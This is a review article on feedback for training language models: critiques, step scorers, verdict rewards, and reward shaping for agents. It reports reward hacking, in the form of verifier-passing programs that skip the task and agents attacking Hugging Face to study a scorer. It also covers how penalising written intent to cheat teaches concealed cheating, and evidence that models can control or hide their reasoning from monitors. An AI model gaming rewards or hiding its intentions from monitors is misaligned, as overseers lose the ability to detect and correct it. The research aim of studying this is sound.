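Waiting for the verifier to confirm a success before changing the weights protects the model from a bad critique. After training on 4,000 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 46.3% on eight tests with MulFeRL, 39.6% with GRPO and 38.8% with SDPO. MulFeRL also makes extra attempts at the hardest problems, which could account for part of the gain.

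In ExPO, a method from 2025, the model receives a problem and the correct answer, writes reasoning that leads to the answer, and then trains on this reasoning. Its own explanation is usually closer to how it already writes than an expert's solution would be, so it may be easier to learn from. However, the model can invent plausible but invalid reasoning for an answer it already has. Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggests that training on reasoning written with the solution in view can also make a model overconfident.

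GEPA, also from 2025, improves the prompt and keeps the model's weights fixed. A language model reads records of attempts, including any errors or comments, then revises the prompt. GEPA keeps several versions, because one that is worse on average may still be best for some problems. The GEPA paper reports better results than GRPO with up to 35 times fewer attempts. A prompt can store a lesson such as "check that the list isn't empty before dividing", but it seems less suited to skills that are hard to put into words.

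### Separating the explanation from the extra help

When a model improves after reading a critique, the gain may come from the explanation or from the critic's knowledge of how to solve the problem. A stronger critic can reveal part of the solution, which makes the method similar to distillation from a stronger teacher. MulFeRL accepts critiques from a person, another model or the learner itself, so interpreting its gain requires knowing which source was used.

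Lampinen and colleagues showed that the content of the explanations mattered by replacing relevant explanations with irrelevant ones. But the program that generated the explanations had access to which feature earned the reward, so the explanations gave the agents information they would otherwise have had to discover.

Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiment comes closer to testing explanations without a stronger teacher. The model itself produced the successful attempts, and the error messages came from running the code. These messages showed what the program had done, but not how to fix it. Adding them to the successful attempts raised accuracy from 42.6% to 48.3%.

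Li, Nijkamp and colleagues replaced outside explanations with the model's own critiques of its failed attempts at science questions. With these critiques, VPD averaged 78.1% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 77.2% when it used successful attempts as feedback. For Qwen3-1.7B, the critiques did worse, at 72.0% compared with 74.3%. If the critic is given only the attempt and its verdict, its comments can't add outside information about the answer, but they can still help the model apply what it has already learned to the step that went wrong. The larger model seems to have been better at this.

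## Does scoring each step work better than scoring the answer?

A score for each step conveys less than an explanation, but it still shows where a solution went wrong, and reinforcement learning can use it directly. The scores usually come from another model. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes the two common types of scoring model. An answer scorer (outcome reward model) estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is right, while a step scorer (process reward model) estimates the probability that each step is right.

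Developers can use a scorer to pick the best of many finished solutions without changing the model that wrote them, or they can train that model on the scores. A scorer that is good enough to pick solutions may still give poor rewards for training.

### Right answers from wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on the GSM8K school math problems. They counted wrong final answers and had people check the steps of solutions whose final answers were right. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and then gave the right answer, 12.

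The researchers trained one version of the model on the demonstrations in GSM8K. They gave another version five examples in its prompt, then trained it repeatedly on its own attempts that reached the right answer. Each version made 96 attempts per test problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with the help of a scorer.

| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
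|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right-or-wrong signal | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Demonstrations | Answer scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Demonstrations | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Right-or-wrong signal | Answer scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The right-or-wrong signal was nearly as good as demonstrations for getting the answer right, but it led to more bad reasoning. The step scorer had little advantage over the answer scorer on either measure. The figures for wrong steps are noisy. The 3.5% figure would be 0.5% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 6.5% if one was enough.

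The answer scorer did well partly because it had learned to judge steps. Its training labels marked every step right if the solution's final answer was right, and wrong otherwise. Yet its predictions agreed with 85% of the human step labels and 77% of the labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than checking the final answer by working it out. They warn that this may not be true outside mathematics.

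They also trained models on the scores, starting from the one that had learned from demonstrations. In each round, they fine-tuned it on solutions they had either selected using verdicts or the answer scorer, or built by using the step scorer to choose each step. When the model then gave a single answer to each problem, its error rate fell from 41.1% to 35.0% with verdicts, 34.4% with step scores and 31.2% with the answer scorer. Step scores were barely better than verdicts as a training signal, although this step scorer had learned from only 1,560 human-labelled solutions.

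### Picking one of 1,860 solutions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels. People hired by OpenAI judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The researchers trained a step scorer on these labels and used it to choose among 1,860 solutions per problem, all written by a model based on GPT-4. They chose not to train that model with reinforcement learning.

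The score for a solution was the product of its step scores. Three steps scored at 0.95 each give a solution score of 0.86, and changing one of them to 0.2 lowers it to 0.18. The product slightly favours short solutions, since ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82 and thirty give 0.55. Using the lowest step score instead worked almost as well.

The step scorer chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than either the answer scorer or majority voting. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions per problem, the step scorer was right on 72.9% of problems, the answer scorer on 63.8% and majority voting on 61.3%.

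These scorers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. They trained small scorers on the same solutions with different kinds of labels, using their large step scorer in place of human labellers. Scorers trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. Scorers trained on whole-solution labels came second when the large scorer marked a solution wrong for any bad step, and last when the label depended only on the final answer. Answer checking was therefore weaker partly because it approved solutions with bad reasoning.

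Their results also suggest why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference. A few step labels were about as useful as many answer labels, and step labels had an advantage when there were more of them.

This is strong evidence that step labels help to train a scorer, but much weaker evidence about training a policy on step scores. The researchers multiplied the step scores together, which discarded the location of the error, and they did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions. Choosing among solutions also exploits a scorer's mistakes less than training on its scores does. Even so, on the easiest problems, the answer scorer did slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, because it scored a few wrong ones too highly. Training can make such solutions more common.

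### Where step scores come from

Human labels are the most direct source, but expensive. Lightman and colleagues made labellers pass a 30-question test before starting and kept testing them during the work. To save effort, they mostly showed labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers, which contain at least one mistake that the current step scorer has probably missed. They estimated that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

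A computer can also label steps by the method behind VinePPO, counting how many of a model's continuations from each point reach the correct answer. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists several projects, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, that labelled steps this way and then trained step scorers on the labels. The table applies the method to the student's solution of 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4, with invented results for eight continuations from each point.

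| Continue after | Correct endings | Share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | |
| 5x − 10 = 3x + 4 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.125 |
| 5x − 3x = 4 − 10 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| 2x = −6 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0 |
| x = −3 | 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.125 |

The change in the share shows where the error is without a human having to read the solution. The share after line 2 isn't quite zero because one continuation corrected the error. But eight continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true share after line 1 is 0.75, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8), or about 0.15, so the +0.125 could easily be chance. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a 20-step solution would need 160 extra continuations.

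A general-purpose language model can instead act as a judge. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, ask a model to grade an attempt on a scale with 20 levels. Ordinary judging uses only the model's most probable grade, whereas their method averages all the grades, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the judge gives one attempt a 20% chance of grade 3, 50% of grade 4 and 30% of grade 5, and gives another attempt 40%, 50% and 10% for the same grades. Ordinary judging gives both a 4, but the averages are 4.1 and 3.7. The method can score steps by grading the attempt so far after each one.

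Finer grades remove ties but don't make the judge reliable. In one example, Kwok and colleagues compared a correct and an incorrect attempt 100 times. An ordinary judge with five grades scored the correct one higher 12 times and tied them the other 88 times. With averaged 20-level grades, the correct attempt scored higher 77 times and the incorrect one 23 times. Across many pairs of attempts at computer tasks, the best version of the method ranked the correct attempt higher about 78% of the time.

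### Correct steps and promising steps

Human labels and continuations measure different things. A human labeller can say whether a step is valid, while continuations estimate whether it makes a right answer more likely. A student who has reached 5x − 10 = 3x + 4 could write any of these next:

| Next line | Valid? | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5x − 3x = 4 + 10 | Yes | Rises |
| 3x + 4 = 5x − 10 | Yes | About the same |
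| (5x − 10)² = (3x + 4)² | Yes | Probably falls |
| "The answer looks like 7" | Not justified | Rises |

Squaring both sides is valid, but it makes the equation harder and adds a false solution, x = 0.75. The guess would help the student get full marks from an answer key, though it explains nothing.

Lightman and colleagues asked labellers to call a step positive only if it was correct and made progress, and neutral if it was reasonable but made none. Early in the project, labellers built solutions by choosing among suggested steps, and some got stuck in long runs of neutral ones. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) raises a related concern, that a scorer used to guide an unfinished solution may rate the existing steps without accounting for where they lead.

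A model rewarded with the share itself at each step can collect another 0.75 each time it repeats line 1. Rewarding the change in the share prevents this, because repeating a line leaves the share unchanged. Over a whole attempt, the changes add up to the final result minus the starting share, which is 0 − 0.625 in the example. Every attempt at a problem has the same starting share, so the policy with the highest average total is also the one most likely to get the answer right.

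Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of this result. In reinforcement learning, the expected result after a step is called Q, the expected result before it is called V, and the difference is the advantage:

A(situation, step) = Q(situation, step) − V(situation)

They show that the advantage is a valid step reward whichever policy writes the continuations, whereas using Q as the reward can lead to a worse policy. But this only identifies the best policy and doesn't guarantee that training will find it. In Prakash and Buvanesh's maze, scores from much stronger solvers didn't help the small model.

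### Adding step scores to training on verdicts

DeepSeek-R1-Zero became very good at competition mathematics with rewards for only the answer and its format, so any benefit from step scores has to be judged against that approach. For the same reason, several experiments from 2026 keep the right-or-wrong score for the answer and add something to it.

Kwok and colleagues added their judge's scores to GRPO while training Qwen3-8B on MATH. Training on right-or-wrong verdicts alone took about 1.1 times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. This small difference doesn't include the compute used to run the judge. The judge gave one score to each whole solution, so the result isn't evidence for step scores. The researchers did score individual steps when they trained a robot on a simulated task with a ketchup bottle. Training with the ordinary reward took about 1.8 times as many training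 steps to reach the same success rate, and final success was 69%, compared with 76% with the judge.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails, because GRPO then has nothing to learn from. When a group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers, the method is the same as GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

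Within a failed group, the method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the attempt. It then compares each sum with the group's average, as GRPO does with verdicts. Counting later steps rewards a step that leads to good work. But if every step in a group of three-step attempts scores 0.5, the sums are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so training makes the opening steps more probable and the final ones less probable, even though all the steps scored the same.

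The experiments with the smaller model show how much the verdict matters. These are averages of the published scores on six mathematics tests:

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdicts only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% |
| Verdicts, with the product when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit only | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Training on step scores alone made the model much worse, because it learned to write what the scorer rated highly. Step scores helped a little when the verdict on the final answer took priority. The paper's abstract reports average improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for a larger one, but these are relative gains, equal to 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. About 70% of the smaller model's increase came from one of the six tests. Dr. GRPO, which uses only verdicts, averaged 26.6%, so using verdicts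 better was enough to achieve more than half of the smaller model's gain.

The step scorer also had 7 billion weights and had learned from other data, so it brought outside knowledge to a 1.5-billion-weight model. Even so, when Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained the model only on problems it still couldn't solve after a round of GRPO, almost all its answers remained wrong.

In *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward steps without using a separate scorer. After each step, they measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and they reward the step only if that probability reaches a new high. Suppose the probability of the correct answer, "7", starts at 10%, rises to 20%, dips to 15%, returns to 20% and ends at 90%. The rise to 20% earns ln(20/10) = 0.69 and the rise to 90% earns ln(90/20) = 1.50. The recovery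 from 15% to 20% earns nothing, so the model can't get extra reward by lowering the probability and raising it again.

This is called a stepwise reward, but the standard version adds up the gains and applies the total to all the reasoning in the attempt. In the example, the total is ln(90/10), which depends only on the starting and highest probabilities. A version that assigned credit to individual steps did slightly worse, averaging 64.4% on four text tests versus 64.9% for the closest equivalent.

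On the same tests, a 3-billion-weight model averaged 63.9% when trained with verdicts, 63.0% with information gain but no verdicts, and 65.1% with the full method, which also fine-tunes the model on its own correct solutions. A 7-billion-weight model averaged 70.8% with verdicts and 73.5% with the full method. Wang and colleagues ran each comparison only once, so differences of about a point could be due to chance. They also acknowledge that an invalid step can earn a reward if it makes the correct answer more probable, as the guess "looks like 7" would when the answer is 7.

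Their results also show that using a step scorer to choose among solutions is different from using one to train a model. On the text tests, picking one of 16 solutions with an external step scorer reached 77.5%, more than any of their training methods. On the tests with images, it reached only 52.6%, compared with 65.5% for their full method.

### When answers contain enough information

The gains from step scores in training have been modest, and theory offers one possible reason. Jia and colleagues consider a learner with a fixed collection of attempts and only the total reward for each. The learner looks for step rewards that add up to the right totals, by making

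Σ (sum of predicted step rewards − actual total)²

as small as possible. It can then train as if someone had scored every step. For any policy, the error in its predicted average reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, |R| is the number of reward rules the learner considers, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails.

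Learning from final results needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step scores, provided that C is not too large. C measures how poorly the data cover what the new policy will do. If the new policy reaches some situation and takes a certain step there in half of its attempts, and the old policy did so in 1% of the data, C is at least 50. If the data never include that step in that situation, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

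The important part of the proof is that C compares single steps, not whole attempts. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the options don't affect later situations, and the data come from random choices. A new policy that always makes the same choices makes each one twice as often as it appears in the data, so C is 2. The policy's complete sequence is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as frequent as in the data. Earlier reasoning suggested that learning from final results might depend on this larger ratio.

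Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step scores probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. GRPO, for instance, gives every token the same credit rather than working out a reward for each step.

Practice could also differ for other reasons. For a language model, the situation is usually the whole text so far, so the last step identifies the complete attempt. C is then as large as the ratio for whole attempts, and the guarantee can be too weak to be useful for either kind of feedback. Polynomial growth can also require many more attempts. To keep this limit the same for a task with ten times as many steps, the learner would need 1,000 times as many.

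The theorem also assumes that the attempts have already been made. In the four-step puzzle, knowing the first wrong step saved thousands of attempts because the learner could use each reply to decide what to try next, which it can't do with a fixed collection of attempts.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the step scores add up to the final reward, so both kinds of feedback describe the same goal. But people who check reasoning may want something else. The solution about face masks earned full marks for its answer even though its explanation was nonsense, and a model could not learn that from any number of such marks. Uesato and colleagues expect this problem to be worse outside mathematics, where a bad step can help produce a highly rated result. For example, an assistant could manipulate its users to raise their satisfaction ratings.

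## What goes wrong when a system learns to satisfy the signal?

Training improves whatever the signal measures. If the signal misses part of what its designers wanted, a model can raise its score without getting better at the task. Different forms of feedback miss different things. A right-or-wrong signal gives full marks to any attempt that passes the check, while a step score rewards steps that look good to the judge. Fine-tuning on demonstrations has no score to exploit, but the model learns the author's mistakes and habits along with the method.

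A system can learn to satisfy the signal without doing anything that looks like cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. The signal was correct every time, but it rewarded running right and seeking the coin equally, so it could not favour the intended habit. The difference would have shown only if the coin had been moved.

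### Programs that pass without solving the problem

Formal verification should be one of the hardest checks to fool. A developer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it for every possible input, whereas unit tests try only a sample of inputs.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs in Dafny, a language with an automatic prover. An attempt received a reward of 1 if the prover accepted it, 0.1 if it compiled but the prover rejected it, and 0 otherwise. Attempts that changed the specification or switched off the prover also received 0.

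The average reward on 265 unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Allowing for partial credit, between 53% and 58% of the programs passed at the peak. But when Tan read the logged attempts at five of these tasks, he found that programs could pass without doing the intended work. In a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 would pass. In a task about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that calculated the answer, and the program only had to call it.

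The prover was right both times, because the programs did meet their specifications. Tan concludes that replacing a learned reward model with a verifier moves the problem of reward design into the specification.

Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts, but a later step in the project gives a rough idea of how common the opportunities for them were. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark on difficulty, how well the specification matched the problem, and how much of the solution the specification revealed. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the same original source passed the filter, though some of the others may have failed only because they were too easy.

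In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. METR's Ajeya Cotra told Axios that the agents kept studying the scorer after they had found the answers (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Because the attack happened in an evaluation, we can't tell from it which training rewards, if any, had encouraged this behaviour.

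### A more faithful signal, but a sparser one

Tan then trained on the filtered tasks, first with one attempt per problem and later with up to four. Before each retry, Tan gave the model its last failed program and Dafny's error messages.

| Experiment | What the figures measure | Before training | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, one attempt | Average reward | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
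| Filtered tasks, one attempt | Average reward | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Filtered tasks, up to four attempts | Tasks solved | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

According to Tan, filtering made the reward a more faithful measure of programming ability but also sparser, which made learning harder. GRPO needs groups in which attempts receive different scores. Before training, at most 2.2% of attempts at the original test tasks can have passed, so at most 16% of groups of eight would have contained both passes and failures. On the filtered tasks, at most 0.3% of attempts passed, so at most 2.4% of groups would have been mixed. Partial credit creates some score differences within the remaining groups, but from those the model learns only to write code that compiles.

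Some of this sparsity had little to do with making the signal faithful. The filter removed easy tasks as well as faulty ones, and the new experiments required a more complicated output format. In the four-attempt experiment, about 70% of the model's early answers broke that format. A developer could keep a task and repair its weak specification, so that an easy problem still gives frequent rewards, but only for real solutions. Tan suggests starting with tasks that the model sometimes solves and moving on to harder ones as it improves.

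The experiments differed in too many ways to show that error messages caused the rise from 9.7% to 31.1%. The four-attempt experiment used a model with 30 billion weights and a different reward. The 9.7% is also an average reward, which a model could earn with output that almost always compiled but never passed. It comes from the end of a run that had reached 24.7% before going badly wrong in its last 30 steps.

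Error messages seem to have rarely helped the model repair a program. In the logged test episodes, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt, and the model recovered from only 3 of 233 failed first attempts. Training had mostly improved its first attempts.

### Partial credit and pleasing the judge

In 293 of 558 training episodes with a failed first attempt, the model's later attempts shrank to almost nothing. On one task, the model first wrote a substantial loop that Dafny couldn't prove correct, then replaced it with an empty program body. The reward rules may have contributed, because an empty body that compiles earns 0.1, the same as a serious attempt with a gap in its proof.

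Suppose four of eight attempts compile, earning 0.1 each, but none passes. The average score and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so GRPO's usual formula gives an advantage of +1 to the four that compile and −1 to the rest. The advantages would be the same if four attempts had passed and four had scored 0. If one attempt passes and the other seven only compile, each of the seven gets −0.38. Partial credit therefore has its strongest effect on tasks the model can't yet solve, where no passing attempt outweighs it.

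During the four-attempt experiment, the share of test attempts that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, while the share that passed rose from 1–2% to about 10%. A program has to compile before it can pass, so the gain in compiling was useful. But it also shows that a reward can rise mostly because the system gets better at the easier part of a task.

A learned judge can also be wrong about whether a step is good. This is why the small model in the VeriGate experiments did much worse with step scores alone than with verdicts.

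### What the model copies from a demonstration

In supervised fine-tuning, the model pays a penalty for departing from the demonstration, even where the demonstration is wrong. Suppose a teacher writes "4 − 10" instead of "4 + 10" in 10% of the demonstrations, and the model gives the wrong sign a probability q. The average penalty is

−0.1 ln q − 0.9 ln(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = 0.1. The best possible imitator would make the mistake exactly as often as the teacher. A model that had nearly stopped making it, with q = 0.01, would have a penalty of 0.47 instead of 0.33, and further training would push it back toward the teacher's error rate. A right-or-wrong signal would push q toward 0.

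Always choosing the most probable token avoids a slip this rare. Discarding demonstrations with wrong final answers also removes most slips. Bad habits are harder to filter out, because a correct solution can still teach them. In Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, a model's AIME score fell by more than half after it trained on confident answers that were written with the solution in view and would all have matched an answer key.

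### Should written reasoning earn rewards?

Kim and colleagues could see the change in habits because the model wrote out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought. Overseers can also read this text to look for misconduct. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model is easier to catch if it writes that it intends to cheat.

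An obvious response is to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. Suppose honest attempts at a hard problem pass 20% of the time, cheating always passes, and a monitor deducts 1 point if it finds an intention to cheat in the reasoning.

| Behaviour | Average verdict | Deduction | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
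| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the deduction, a system gains nothing by cheating openly and scores highest by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. Without the deduction, the verdicts would still encourage cheating, but some of it would appear in the reasoning, and the developers could then fix the faulty check. Tan, for example, discovered the weak specifications in his project by reading attempts and could not have discovered them from the score.

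*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, warns that the reasoning may become less informative and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. One precaution is to keep the reasoning hidden from the graders that set rewards, but companies have found this hard to do reliably. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case in which OpenAI's graders assessed the reasoning by mistake during some recent training. OpenAI presented evidence that this did not make the reasoning less useful to monitors, and the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

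Anthropic made a similar mistake when it exposed about 8% of the chains of thought from one of its models, Claude Mythos, to the reward function, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected two other models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A record of what the graders could see would be a sensible part of that documentation.

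Reasoning may not stay informative even if it is hidden from graders. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described tests in March 2026 in which most models obeyed instructions about what to write in their reasoning less than 10% of the time. This was reassuring, because a model with so little control would struggle to hide its intentions there. But Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* later reported that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. These results don't show what caused the change, and OpenAI is investigating other ways to monitor its models.

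### Supervising the process instead

*The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the AI research organisation Ought, argues for another response, which is to supervise the process instead of the outcome. One practical reason is that nobody can wait 30 years to find out whether a forecast or a policy was good and then train on the result.

The other reason is safety. People can't fully distinguish what is good from what only seems good by measuring results. If a capable system can raise its score most easily by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions, training on that score will eventually encourage it to do so. Ought proposes dividing a task into parts that people understand and judging each part by whether it is the right thing to do. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could search for studies, check the quality of each one and combine those that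 pass. People would trust the conclusion because of the method, as engineers trusted the plan for the James Webb Space Telescope before the telescope had worked in space.

Ought also recognized that developers might not choose this approach, because training all the parts together on the final result will nearly always do better on any single measure, even though the parts then lose their separate meanings. The essay, written in 2022, added that AI systems were not yet good at gaming their metrics. Since then, developers have relied heavily on rewards for results in mathematics and programming, and METR has found that agents can now put a lot of effort into understanding a scorer. The proposal still has supporters, and *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* notes that a version of it is now called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval).

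Supervising process doesn't always require grading the chain of thought. A judge can assess a list of studies without reading how the model decided what to search for. The two proposals conflict when the reasoning is the only record of the process, as in much of the research on step scores in mathematics, where scorers judged the model's written reasoning. Grading that text can correct nonsense that happens to end in the right answer, such as the solution about face masks. But it also teaches the model to write reasoning that satisfies the grader, so the text becomes weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

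Whether to grade the reasoning depends on what it is for. In a tutoring system, the explanation is part of the product, so there is a good case for grading it. For an agent that can run commands on other people's computers, reasoning that reveals signs of trouble is probably more useful than tidy reasoning. A developer could also ask for a separate write-up and grade only that, though the write-up might describe a method the model didn't use.

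Even with this arrangement, the two approaches carry different risks. If a developer rewards results but doesn't grade the reasoning, the model still has an incentive to game the check, and the developer relies on someone noticing when it does. Ought's approach removes much of that incentive but needs a judge who can tell a good step from one that only looks good. The scorer in the VeriGate experiments could not do this well enough to train a model on school and competition mathematics, where checking a step is much easier than in policy or long-range forecasting.

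## How should the reward for a planning system be designed?

A planning system chooses a sequence of actions to reach a later result. Examples include route finders and language-model agents that search the web or run programs before answering. The reward often arrives long after the actions that earned it, so developers add rewards along the way. But an early action can also corrupt the later check of the result, and more frequent rewards don't prevent that.

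### What imitation and reinforcement learning pick up about routes

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reduced planning to finding a path through a network. In one version, each point was an arrangement of coloured blocks and each connection was a legal move of one block. The main experiments used a random network of 100 points and a tiny single-layer language model. The model first learned from demonstrations, which were ten random walks for each training pair of start and destination. The test used pairs it had never seen.

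The researchers proved that if an imitator's next step depends only on where it is and where it is going, the best possible imitator chooses each step as often as the demonstrations do. Suppose the points are cities. Some demonstrations go from Berlin to Vienna, and others show that Hamburg connects to Berlin. A person would combine the two facts to get from Hamburg to Vienna. But if no demonstration bound for Vienna passes through Hamburg, the imitation loss does not determine the next step there.

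The second method was policy gradient, the family that includes REINFORCE. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no penalty for drift, each update is equivalent to fine-tuning the model on its own correct paths. The equivalence isn't exact for GRPO, which also makes failed attempts less probable. Policy gradient raised test accuracy because the model found new paths, whereas further training on the old demonstrations lowered accuracy.

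Policy gradient also had a drawback. After the model reached 100% training accuracy, the variety of its paths kept shrinking until it produced only one for each pair, and test accuracy eventually fell. This can start by chance, because if the model happens to sample one of two equally good routes more often, that route becomes more probable and the model samples it even more. A planner that produces only one route can't offer an alternative when a train is cancelled. Penalizing drift from the starting policy preserved variety but lowered training accuracy.

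The third method, Q-learning, estimates a value for every possible next step:

value of a step = reward for the step + value of the best step after it

When the only reward was for a complete valid path, Q-learning's accuracy fell to almost zero. Using a nonexistent connection brought no immediate penalty, and the Q-learning formula is based on the best possible continuation after each step, so the values no longer distinguished good steps from bad ones. Q-learning succeeded when steps scored +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for each use of a nonexistent connection. In theory, the values then settle as follows for any next city other than the destination.

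| Does the connection exist? | Can the traveller get to Vienna from there? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | −1 |

All the good next cities have the same value, so the model keeps several routes. It also did much better on the test than the model trained with policy gradient.

This is clear evidence for step scores, but the conditions were unusually favourable. A program that knew the whole network checked every connection, so the scores were exact, unlike those from the learned scorers that made a small model worse at mathematics. Wang and colleagues also note that developers rarely apply Q-learning to language models. Their result supports checking whether each step is legal when a program can do so reliably.

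### Which searches helped?

An agent that answers research questions has no such map. Nearly any search is allowed, but most are useless. After a failed attempt, GRPO penalizes every turn (an action by the agent and the response it gets), even one that found the crucial document.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, estimate the progress made in each turn from how predictable the correct answer has become. After every turn, a frozen copy of the starting model calculates the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The remaining gap d is the negative of that average plus a small constant, and the basic credit for a turn is

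ln(d before the turn / d after the turn)

Suppose the gap starts at 4. A search that reduces it to 2 earns a reward of 0.69, and repeating the search earns 0. Opening the right document reduces the gap to 0.5 and earns 1.39. The total is ln(4 / 0.5) = 2.08, however many useless searches the agent makes. The full method spreads credit across a few turns, because a search may help only when the agent opens one of the results. It also keeps the right-or-wrong reward for the final answer.

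On BrowseComp-Plus, a test that requires chains of searches through a fixed collection of documents, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 35.6% with TRACE and 30.0% with GRPO. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 42.6% with TRACE and 36.4% with GRPO. Giving turn credit the largest weight tested reduced the smaller model's score to 31.1%, and the strongest setting for passing credit back from later turns reduced it to 28.9%, below GRPO's score. The researchers ran each variation only once, so the best settings are uncertain, but turn credit seems to work best as a supplement to the verdict.

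TRACE needs a short, known answer. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, instead have the agent nominate its own useful turns. When its history gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary that cites the turns containing important evidence. Cited turns in successful attempts get extra credit. An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the method compares attempts at the same question:

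- If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite similar searches, those searches get even more credit.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite a search, it gets no extra credit.
- If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it, the penalty can increase.

This method beat its strongest competitor on BrowseComp-Plus by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. The test had only 83 questions, so these leads are about seven and five questions. Smaller gains on two other research tests make it less likely that these leads were due to luck.

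*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) and *VETTA* (2026) divide credit among turns and then among the tokens within each turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes several more approaches, including one in which another language model judges each turn.

### Intermediate rewards that leave the best plan unchanged

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning, and it can change which plan earns the most reward. Suppose a robot is in a corridor, three steps from its goal. It gets 10 points for arriving, which ends the attempt, and it can make at most nine moves. The designer adds 2 points for each move toward the goal and either 0 or −2 for each move away.

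| Route | Total with +2 and 0 | Total with +2 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 16 | 16 |
| Forward and back three times, then to the goal | 22 | 16 |
| Forward and back until the moves run out | 10 | 2 |

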